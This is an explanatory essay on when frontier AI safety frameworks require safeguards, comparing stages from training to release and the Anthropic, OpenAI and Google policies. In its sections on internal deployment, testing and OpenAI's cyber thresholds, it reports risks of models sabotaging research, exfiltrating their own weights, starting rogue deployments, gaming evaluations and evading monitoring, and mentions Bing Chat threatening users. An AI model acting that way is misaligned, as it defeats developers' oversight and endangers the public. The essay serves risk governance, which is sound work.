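# When frontier AI safety frameworks require safeguards: before training, before internal use or before release

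## At which points in a model's life can safeguards be required?

Frontier AI safety frameworks are policies in which developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic set out how they will manage severe risks from frontier models, which are models at or near the highest capability of their time. In a framework, a developer describes abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as coaching a beginner through making a biological weapon, and names the safeguards it will have in place for a model with those abilities. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a guard at the data centre or software that blocks certain questions. The frameworks are mostly voluntary, though a few legal regimes have begun to require parts of them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, 12 companies published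 or updated a framework in 2025.

Policies that promise the same safeguard can require it at different times. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists protections against misuse in all 12 companies' policies and protections against theft of the model in 11. Nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. A promise of strong security can mean security before training starts or only by release, and in the second case the model could be stolen before the security is in place.

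### One model, from plan to misuse

Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a developer plans the training run in detail. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, points out that before training starts, companies know when, where and how they will train. The planned computing power and data also give them some idea of how capable the model will be. There is no model to steal yet, but someone could still spy on the computing cluster, or poison the training data by planting material that gives the model a hidden flaw.

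Pretraining comes first and is usually the largest stage. The model learns to predict text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections in its network whenever it makes an error. These strengths are stored as numbers called model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that a thief who copies the weights needs only chips to run the model on and its architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief might work out from the weights. The report put the cost of running a model of that period at under half a cent for about 750 words. The thief would avoid the much larger cost of training, for which the report cited reported figures of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

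Developers save intermediate versions of the weights during training, so theft becomes possible well before training ends. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) notes that a company can end the risk from its customers by taking a model offline, and the risk from its staff by stopping internal use, but stopping training does not end the risk of theft because the company still holds the weights.

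Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and the training process rewards success. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that, over the year to early 2026, gains in capability came increasingly from work after pretraining and from extra computing power at the time of use. A forecast based on the size of the pretraining run can therefore miss abilities that appear only later. After pretraining, developers also teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes models fresh from pretraining as broadly capable but without built-in safety protocols. Someone who steals a model at that stage gets its knowledge without the refusals. The model also takes actions during RL, so it can cause problems itself. METR warns that AI agents might pursue unintended goals even during training.

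The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommends that developers test earlier models before a training run begins, test the new model at set checkpoints during training, test it extensively before release, and repeat the tests at intervals afterwards. A worrying result during training could lead the developer to pause or adjust the run. Testing carries a small risk, because an outside evaluator who downloads the model creates another copy that could be stolen. The UK government suggests giving evaluators access through an interface instead, unless security is good enough to allow downloads.

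Internal deployment means that the developer's own staff and systems use the model, before or without public release. An employee could misuse it for ideological or practical reasons. The model could also sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company's computers. These possibilities were fairly speculative when METR listed them in January 2025, but they are less so now. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, finds that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without humans knowing. This would be much less serious than a model that nobody can bring back under control, but it could happen before safeguards required at release take effect.

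Release gives people outside the developer access to the model. If the developer keeps the weights and lets customers send requests to its servers, some customers will try to get dangerous help by rephrasing a question or breaking it into steps that look harmless. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without supervision, and nobody can recall it.

Finally, if the developer finds out that a customer has used the model in an attack, it can close the account, tighten its filters or withdraw the model. These measures don't affect copies outside its control. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

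### What each kind of safeguard can stop

Security measures protect the model's weights, and the methods used to create them, against theft and tampering by outside attackers and dishonest employees. Deployment safeguards, such as refusals, filters and account checks, guard against misuse by people who have legitimate access to the model. Containment and monitoring deal with the model's own conduct. The developer limits what the model can access, runs it in an isolated environment, and has people or other software watch what it does.

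These measures also become possible at different times. The Frontier Model Forum describes several families of them, leaving aside organisational security. Developers have to filter dangerous material out of the training data before pretraining, while refusal training comes later. Request filters and checks on who is asking only work once somebody is using the model. All these measures have known weaknesses. For example, a user can supply the knowledge that the developer filtered out, and further training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo the refusals. Developers respond by layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

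Developers may have to secure a model's weights long before they filter customers' requests, mainly because refusals are weak. A model might learn enough biology in pretraining to help make a weapon, months before it has any customers. Its weights can be stolen as soon as the developer saves the first dangerous version, and the developer's filters don't apply to a stolen copy running on the thief's machines. Security is therefore needed once dangerous weights exist, while customer filters can wait until customers have access. Controls on staff and on the model itself are needed at some point in between, or earlier if the model can already do harm during RL.

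This holds only for models that are dangerous to possess. The UK government observes that other models pose a significant risk only after large-scale or irreversible release, so a check before release may be enough for them. METR accepts that such checks prevent many harms, but objects to treating a model as safe until release.

### How strong the security is

"Secure" needs an attacker to mean anything. RAND catalogued 38 ways to steal model weights and defined five Security Levels (SL1 to SL5) according to whom a system can keep out:

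- **SL1** is for amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who attack at random.
- **SL2** is for opportunistic professionals, including capable groups that put only moderate effort into this target. It does not cover the company's own employees.
- **SL3** is for cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
- **SL4** is for most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, the sort they can mount more than 100 times a year.
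- **SL5** is for most of the handful of operations to which the world's most capable states give top priority.

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND is less confident about the highest levels. It defines SL4 as a system that can "likely" thwart its attackers, and SL5 as one for which somebody could "plausibly" make that claim. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 involve but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. RAND left open which models need which level, but warned that some SL5 measures may take years to put in place. A developer that starts work on them only after a test comes back positive could therefore go years without them.

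The insights behind training methods are also worth stealing, and a later RAND report sets out a five-level scale for them, parallel to the one for weights. These insights can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, and they are harder to protect than weights because they are scattered across an organisation.

### Thresholds, gates and if-then commitments

A capability threshold is a specified level of ability at which a developer must have stronger safeguards. A gate is a point in a model's life that the developer may not pass until stated safeguards are in place. An if-then commitment combines the two. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives the general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if it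 needs time to do so.

His example is a model that could give a malicious person seeking advice a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may deploy this model only if a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice. It may keep the model at all only if a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

A developer can break the storage condition before it knows that the condition applies. It finds out what a model can do by testing it, and by then the weights are already on its disks, whether or not security is ready. Karnofsky proposes acting on warning signs, by pausing further development or requiring the safeguards when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near. This is an anticipatory threshold, which the developer either sets below the dangerous level or acts on before a model reaches it. Existing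 tests suit this approach fairly well because most are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the threshold. But a model that passes may not be close to it either, so an anticipatory threshold will sometimes delay a harmless model.

### Where the idea came from

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind on 19 September 2023. Its structure is loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens (Anthropic, 2023). The policy separates "containment risks", which arise from merely possessing a model that could be stolen or escape on its own, from "deployment risks", which arise from active use, including use by staff. Anthropic committed to have the containment measures for its next safety level ready before it trained a model at that level, and the deployment measures ready before it deployed one. It said it would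 pause training if a model's capabilities were about to exceed the level its containment measures covered. As a margin, it counted a model as dangerous if further work costing less than 1% of the training budget would make it so. Anthropic restructured the policy in February 2026 with version 3.0 (*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

Five weeks after Anthropic's first version, and days before hosting an international AI Safety Summit, the UK government described the general approach in a paper, calling it "responsible capability scaling". The paper offered companies options and mandated nothing. The government advised developers to assess risks before development as well as before release, since someone might leak or steal a dangerous model. It listed continued training, internal use, large-scale release, added tools or internet access, and open release as separate stages that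 might each need safeguards. One example was security controls that a company puts in place before even its own staff use a model. Anthropic replied in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed a common set of voluntary commitments, and METR counts four more signatories since then. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits them to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". The companies also promised robust security for unreleased weights and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

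On paper, that covers every stage up to release. In practice, the words "as appropriate" let each company decide how much it does before training, and each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input. To make the phrase more specific, Belfield suggests that before a training run begins, a company could disclose the model's expected capability, whether it will approach a threshold, what security is in place and how much time evaluators will have. The public would get an outline, and governments could get details such as the RAND security level.

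A rule could attach to any of five points. The table shows what each would miss if it were the only gate.

| Gate | What has to wait for safeguards | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The training run | Abilities that nobody forecast, including those that first appear in RL |
| During training | Training beyond a warning sign | Versions saved before the test; the model's actions between tests |
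| Before internal deployment | Use by staff and internal systems | Theft during training; the model's own misbehaviour during RL |
| Before release | Access for customers | Theft, misuse by staff, and the model's own actions inside the company |
| After an incident | Continued access | The first victims; any copy already outside the developer's control |

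## Why require safeguards before any harm has occurred?

Requiring safeguards is easiest to defend at release, because the developer then has a finished model to test and waiting for safeguards delays only its sale. An earlier requirement may delay work on a model that turns out to be harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The arguments for acting early differ in how early a developer would have to act, and in how much they rely on assumptions about models that nobody has built yet.

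### Nobody can recall stolen weights

1. After a thief copies a model's weights, the developer can neither get the copy back nor switch it off.
2. The thief can strip out the model's refusals and run it without filters or monitoring.
3. Some models will be able to do severe damage in the wrong hands.
4. Therefore a developer should have strong security in place before the weights of such a model exist.

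The first two premises are hard to dispute, and most of the disagreement is about the third, a prediction about what future models will let attackers do. How long the loss lasts is also uncertain. Holden Karnofsky, in his essay for the Carnegie Endowment, expects any given ability to become cheaper and easier to produce over time. If he is right, a theft mostly means that dangerous people get the ability sooner. Losing a year could still matter a great deal to people making vaccines or repairing vulnerable software, but the loss is smaller than if the ability would otherwise have stayed secret forever.

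The argument also applies only to security, because a developer can cut off a customer who misuses a model.

### A model can do harm before its release

METR's January 2025 post begins with ordinary products. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before selling them, because the main danger is to the buyer. A powerful AI model is different, since a company that merely possesses it, or uses it in-house, can endanger people who never bought anything. METR compares AI developers with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens and with developers of nuclear technology, who have to take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the result. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

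1. Safeguards that a developer needs only at release do nothing before release.
2. Before release, outsiders can steal the model, staff can misuse it, and the model can act against its developer's intentions.
3. The resulting harm could fall on the public, which has not agreed to the risk and may not know that the model exists.
4. Therefore developers need security, and controls on both staff and models, before release.

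Developers can use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before release. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. It then gave access to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general release, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. A rule that required safeguards only before general release might never have applied to that model.

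Staff may also have a more dangerous version than customers get. Developers keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual refusals, partly to measure what a model can really do. Anthropic used one in a trial of how much Mythos Preview helped people with virology protocols. Delaney and colleagues also worry about sabotage that carries over from one model to the next. A hostile employee, or a misbehaving model, could corrupt the data or the grading software that the company uses to train its next system, and the company might not notice for a long time.

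METR's post describes possibilities and cites no incident, so its second premise rests on reasoning about access and motive. The premise is also weaker for theft than it might look, because Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and may be harder. If so, the months before release add to the time a model is exposed to theft, but they are no more dangerous than the months after. To prevent misuse, a company can vet and monitor its staff far more closely than the general public, but an employee may be able to reach the weights, training systems and security controls, which a customer cannot. Limiting and recording staff access therefore makes much more sense than making staff use the same filters as customers.

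METR asks developers to forecast what their next models will be able to do, to avoid building any that their safeguards can't handle, and to secure their weights before moving on to more powerful models. At a minimum, it says, they should test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. METR also wants them to publish how they make these decisions and to protect whistleblowers better, though it concedes that keeping a model secret gives some protection against theft. Three months after METR's post, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal deployment still appeared to be absent.

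### Strong security takes years to build

1. Protection against the best-resourced attackers takes years of construction and hardware design.
2. A developer can train a new model in months.
3. A developer that starts on security only when a model needs it will therefore hold the model for a long time without it.
4. Therefore it should start before it plans to train such a model.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed support for the first premise. This preliminary draft, from an industry task force that Thiergart helps to lead, describes what a company would need to resist an operation by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with years to spend and up to $1 billion. The company would disconnect the network it uses for training and internal work from the outside world. It would keep the weights in enclaves, each inside a single building,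 with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Nobody would enter the most sensitive areas alone.

Much of this security is difficult to add later. A company has to design its buildings for it, and chipmakers need years to develop security features, so a customer who wants to influence a chip has to get involved during its design. The trade publication SecurityWeek, covering RAND's 2024 study, said the wait for the necessary measures could be five years. RAND normally advises companies to complete one Security Level before investing in the next, but it advises those that must climb several levels within a few years to start on the slowest measures immediately.

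These long waits apply to the highest security levels, so the argument is strong for a model that a powerful state would try hard to steal and weak for one that interests only ordinary criminals. The argument also concerns when to start building security rather than when to hold back a training run. The task force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. A developer could keep training models while it prepares that option.

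Requiring safeguards before training also assumes that a period of weak security would be worse than the delay. RAND's interviews with experts show how hard this is to judge at the highest security levels. Some thought that SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. If the second group is right, a developer that must have protection from those states before training could never start.

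### Tests find an ability only after it exists

A developer that waits for a test to confirm that a model has a dangerous ability will already be storing the model's weights, as in Karnofsky's example. To have security ready in time, it must act on forecasts or warning signs.

Tests have also become less reliable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous ability. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

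Anthropic's experience shows how long doubt about a model's risk can last. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the company's framework, says it activated its "ASL-3" protections, which combine stronger security with stricter filters, in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable work that included a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold that would be crossed early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to persuade the rest of the world to act.

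The evidence is consistent with seeing those protections as either sensible insurance or a long false alarm. That uncertainty is also a problem for the argument, because if months of work on a finished model can't show how dangerous it is, a forecast made before training will usually be less conclusive. Anyone who wants developers to act on forecasts has to accept that they will sometimes secure or postpone a model that didn't need it.

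Developers can't cheaply add training data filtering after a worrying test. Karnofsky noted for the Carnegie Endowment that repeating a training run to remove more material would be very costly.

### An invented example: how much does an earlier gate reduce theft?

The numbers in this example are invented. A model spends six months in training and six months in internal use. The chance that someone steals it is 10% a year with weak security and 2% a year with strong security.

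If a rule requires strong security only at release, the model is under weak security for the whole year, and the chance of theft before release is 10%. If the rule applies when training ends, the chance is about 5% during the half-year of training and 1% during the half-year of internal use, or roughly 6% in total. If the rule applies before training, the chance is 2%.

On these figures, each move to an earlier gate reduces the risk by about four percentage points. This even split assumes every version of the model is equally worth stealing. A version saved in the first week of pretraining can do very little, so a thief might not want it. In the table's middle column, only versions from the last two months of training are worth stealing. In the last column, every version is again equally worth stealing, but internal use lasts only six weeks, about as long as Anthropic used Mythos Preview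 before announcing it.

| When the rule demands strong security | Original example | Only the last two months of training matter | Six weeks of internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| When training ends | 6% | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| At release | 10% | 6.8% | 6.4% |

The best time to require safeguards depends on the model. Securing a model at the end of training achieves most of the reduction in risk if early versions are worthless, but very little if internal use is short, because most of the exposure is already over by then.

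The example also leaves out the harm from delaying training when strong security isn't ready. In the original version, requiring that security at the start of training instead of the end prevents about four thefts in every 100 such models. That is worthwhile only if one theft would do at least 25 times as much damage as one delay. If only the last two months matter, a theft would have to do about 70 times as much damage.

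Several other things are missing. Attackers would probably try harder to steal a more capable model, and an intruder who got in under weak security might still have access after the upgrade. A single percentage also doesn't distinguish criminals, whom a company can realistically keep out, from major states. Strong protection for the weights would still leave the training methods exposed.

### The case for waiting for evidence

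People can accept that theft is permanent and still want to wait, because they doubt that anyone knows which models are dangerous enough to hold back. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several statements of this view and argues against it. The investor Martin Casado would leave existing rules alone until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton write that no past data exists for calibrating estimates of the danger from human-level AI. A group of 17 other authors wants risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily.

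Some supporters of early action concede much of this. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) writes that one would want to know which steps of making biological and chemical weapons an AI system could help with, for which weapons and attackers, and by how much. When he wrote, nobody had a system with the feared abilities that they could study. His earlier Carnegie essay offers a partial way around this problem, since many threats call for the same safeguards. For example, a company can secure its model weights without knowing whether a terrorist or a foreign intelligence service will try to steal them.

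Early safeguards also burden developers whether or not the danger is real. RAND says that SL4 requires sacrificing significantly more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Some of its experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, urges companies to prepare for SL5 but argues that separating information as strictly as secret government programmes typically do would make them too much less productive. Under the draft SL5 standard, large amounts of data could leave an enclave only on encrypted drives, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

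Safeguards burden customers too, because filters meant to block dangerous requests also block some harmless ones. Karnofsky describes Anthropic staff handling complaints about this and deciding who should get an exemption.

Third, real use reveals problems that laboratory tests miss. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an assistant for browsing the web, and users found that it sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. It could not directly hurt anyone, so the problem came to light with little harm. Karnofsky accepts that reacting is the better approach to risks that are hard to foresee and build up through many small incidents. But Casper and colleagues point out that Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other researchers learned much less than they might have. Learning from deployment also makes little sense for theft, because the first clear sign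 of a problem could be the loss of a dangerous model.

Finally, a rule written too early may direct effort to the wrong safeguards. Karnofsky says that Anthropic's ASL-3 standard led the company to concentrate on protecting weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He considers the limits a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. Strict requirements can also bias a company's judgment of whether a model has reached the threshold that triggers them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), Anthropic said it changed its framework partly because it had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, since doing so would have required very expensive measures or even a pause.

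Casper and colleagues reply that governments won't necessarily get more evidence by waiting, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers tend to study the harms that are easiest to measure. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch in 1986, and those successes contributed to engineers neglecting the warnings. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years. Casper and colleagues conclude that the first rules should require companies and governments to look for risks and report what they find.

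This reply works well for testing and disclosure, which produce the evidence that sceptics ask for. It is a weaker justification for expensive security before training, which may prevent a disaster but provides little evidence about whether the model is dangerous.

### Releasing rules early and revising them

In a 2024 article, Karnofsky proposes that AI developers publish imperfect safety commitments early, try to carry them out and revise them often, much as software companies release a limited product, see what goes wrong and improve it. Other industries have taken decades to develop mature risk management, and firm answers about AI's risks may come only after dangerous systems exist. He therefore thinks it unrealistic either to halt AI until the science of risk is mature or to put off all safety rules until then.

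The first frameworks were openly provisional. OpenAI labelled its framework "Beta", and Google DeepMind called its own exploratory. Karnofsky suggests that critics should worry less about missing rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions listed in them. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

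He recognises that governments can't work quite like this, because each change to a law means another political fight. He suggests laws that leave the details to companies but require them to publish their risk management practices and submit to outside audits. Governments could also set up expert institutes with limited powers, or give courts general guidance on lawsuits over AI harms.

Some evidence suggests that provisional commitments can work. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to "jailbreaks" (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals) without something very much like its framework. The work required many teams with other priorities to cooperate, and a public goal gave them a reason to. This is the judgement of someone who worked on the policy, and he is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

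But a company can also revise a commitment when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic dropped several in February 2026, citing its competitors as one reason, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of whether people can trust the company's promises. Karnofsky answers that a binding promise helps only if its makers foresaw the future correctly, and otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals, with embarrassment as the penalty for missing them. Such goals are a reasonable way to learn which safeguards work, but a weak way to enforce a gate, which is meant to stop a developer that wants to proceed.

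### Which gate each argument supports

Only the argument from theft leads directly to requiring safeguards before training. Strictly, it requires security before the first dangerous version of the weights exists, which could be well into the training run. A developer with good tests at its checkpoints might begin under weaker security and stop at a warning sign. That plan is risky because security is slow to build and test results can arrive late, so a developer that stops may have to wait years for the security it needs. These delays strengthen the case for requiring security before training, but if theft could be undone, they would show only that developers should start preparing early.

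The risk that staff will misuse a model is a reason to require safeguards before internal use, but not earlier, because staff can't misuse a model they don't yet have. (An employee copying the weights during training is theft, which is a security matter.) The risk that a model will act on its own is also a reason to require safeguards before internal use, or earlier if the model can already do harm during reinforcement learning. This risk is especially pressing for models that do AI research, because their most important use is inside the company.

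The argument for waiting is strongest against requiring safeguards before training, when a developer has only a forecast to rely on and may have to postpone the entire run. Before internal use, the developer has a model to test, and restricting and logging access is far less burdensome than waiting for a new data centre. Someone who finds the threat models unconvincing can therefore reject requiring safeguards before training and still accept requiring them before internal use.

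## What do the companies' frameworks require, and at which stage?

OpenAI and Google both require most protections against misuse only when outsiders get access to a model, but both want security in place earlier. OpenAI has also pledged to stop developing any model that becomes extremely dangerous during training until the company has worked out which safeguards would be enough. Google makes no equivalent pledge for biological, chemical or cyber abilities.

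### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It sets two capability thresholds in each risk area. A "High" model significantly increases existing risks, while a "Critical" model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat.

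| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cyber | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or invents and carries out new attacks when given only a goal |

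OpenAI requires safeguards for a model with High capability before deploying it. If the model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI also requires them during development, even if it never intends to release the model. OpenAI's announcement of the framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists five criteria for prioritizing which capabilities to prepare for in advance. One is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, which is also the main reason for securing model weights early.

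OpenAI's detailed requirements for High models vary by area. For biology and chemistry, it requires protections against misuse before "external deployment", so its own staff can use the model before those protections are ready. For cyber, it also requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, for "large-scale internal deployment". In both areas, OpenAI wants appropriate security controls in place earlier, while it is developing a High model.

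The cyber requirement sets no number of users or AI agents above which internal use counts as large-scale. It is also unclear whether every High cyber model needs misalignment safeguards, or only one that can also work for long periods without direction. OpenAI explains the risk by describing a model with both abilities, which could get past the software that confines or monitors it.

To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI starts with automated tests on a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests. It treats the results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, can ask for slower and more expensive tests, and judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process.

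Every model covered by the framework goes through the automated tests before deployment. OpenAI says it will also test a suitable checkpoint during development if its forecasts and analysis of possible harms justify it. This matters for the Critical rule, because a requirement that applies during development does little if the first serious test happens at the end. OpenAI partly covers the gap by also applying the rule to models "forecasted to reach" Critical, which helps only if the forecast is right.

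### The pledge to halt development

For a Critical model, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". The April 2025 version of its framework did not specify them. OpenAI said it had no Critical models at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one.

The pledge is strict in that work must stop if there is no standard for safeguards, even if nobody has shown that a Critical model is unmanageable. But OpenAI writes the standard, so it also controls when the halt ends. On its own, the clause would let development resume once OpenAI had described adequate safeguards, before it had built them. Other parts of the framework rule this out by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but OpenAI's leadership decides what is sufficient.

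An OpenAI model reached the Critical level before the company published its planned framework update. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted on 1 September, designated Astra the company's first Critical model, for cyber ability. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had said the company would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that most of the existing framework dated from December 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten version by early December 2026, so the April 2025 text is still current.

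The company did publish several posts in the meantime, and they add requirements at earlier stages:

- In August, OpenAI required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.
- OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release in September, described an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.
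- At the end of September, the company published guidelines for RL covering alignment training, containment and monitoring. They did not extend to internal or external deployment, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.
- OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

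The November arrangement is the closest OpenAI has come to a full sequence of checks. Under the April 2025 text, a High biology model could go into internal use without any special review of what staff might do with it. The posts could also count as the missing specification for cyber. *Path to Astra* requires safeguards at the Critical level to robustly stop malicious users from developing attacks on hardened systems, and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. It sets no such standard for biology, so unless OpenAI has specified one elsewhere, a Critical biology model would still trigger the halt.

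### OpenAI's second framework

Another OpenAI policy for the same models, the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. For biology and cyber, its second and third tiers repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word.

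At every tier, however, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, and that it may approve further development and internal use when the risk is acceptable. It does not promise to halt until it has specified safeguards. The policy applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the concern is a model getting around human oversight.

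A model rated Critical for biology that had never been released outside the company would therefore trigger a halt under the Preparedness Framework, while the legal document might not cover it. OpenAI's strictest promise about training is in the Preparedness Framework, which it did not write for regulators. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, and that the Preparedness Framework may go beyond what the law requires.

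### Google's separate rules for security and deployment

Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. Its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, describe the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a route Google can foresee. The level for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons covers help for people with low to medium resources, and the cyber level covers help with high-impact attacks. In both cases, the help must be enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

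Google and OpenAI use "Critical" differently. Google has no High level below its Critical levels, and its Critical level for biology is closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical, because it concerns attackers with modest resources rather than experts inventing new threats. Version 3.1 of Google's framework also introduced lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that would be significant but not severe. There is one for biological and chemical weapons but none for cyber.

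Google tries to act before a model reaches a Critical level. It sets "alert thresholds", and when a model reaches one, the company assesses how close the model is to the Critical level and prepares a response. The response usually includes safeguards, but if Google thinks the model is still far from that level, it may move the alert threshold instead.

The framework treats security and deployment safeguards separately. If a model reaches a biological, chemical or cyber level, deployment safeguards must reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Google requires this "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". It says background checks, access restrictions and similar controls already deal with the risk of its own staff misusing such a model.

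This is reasonable if the only worry is a malicious employee, whom Google can vet and watch. It is much weaker if the worry is the model's own behaviour, and Google makes an exception for that. When a model becomes capable of evading basic oversight, or reaches one of the AI research thresholds, Google requires the remaining risk to be acceptable before "high-risk" internal deployment as well.

Security is one of the conditions in Google's framework for accepting the risk of further development as well as external deployment, so on paper Google could find that it should not keep training a model with poorly protected weights. Google can meet the condition by applying the security level it recommends, by deciding that its existing protection is adequate (for example, because it matches what other companies give similar models), or by concluding that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh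 the risks. The framework does not say that training will stop if none of these applies.

*Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reported in September that Google had raised security for three types of dangerous capability. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google recommends level 2+ as the minimum for the whole industry for models at the biological, cyber and manipulation levels. Google says its own security may often exceed its recommendations, but it can also accept less security than it recommends.

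The timing of Google's tests weakens the security condition further. Google has to fully assess a new model before its first external deployment, but can skip this for low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers. During development, it checks models "as appropriate". Google also says it may wait until a model reaches a threshold to decide on specific safeguards, because it can't always predict which will be suitable. OpenAI also had difficulty predicting safeguards for its Critical level, but promised to stop work until it knew which would be suitable.

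### What happens when a competitor is less careful

Both companies may lower their requirements because of what others have released, reasoning that withholding a dangerous ability does little good if it is already freely available elsewhere.

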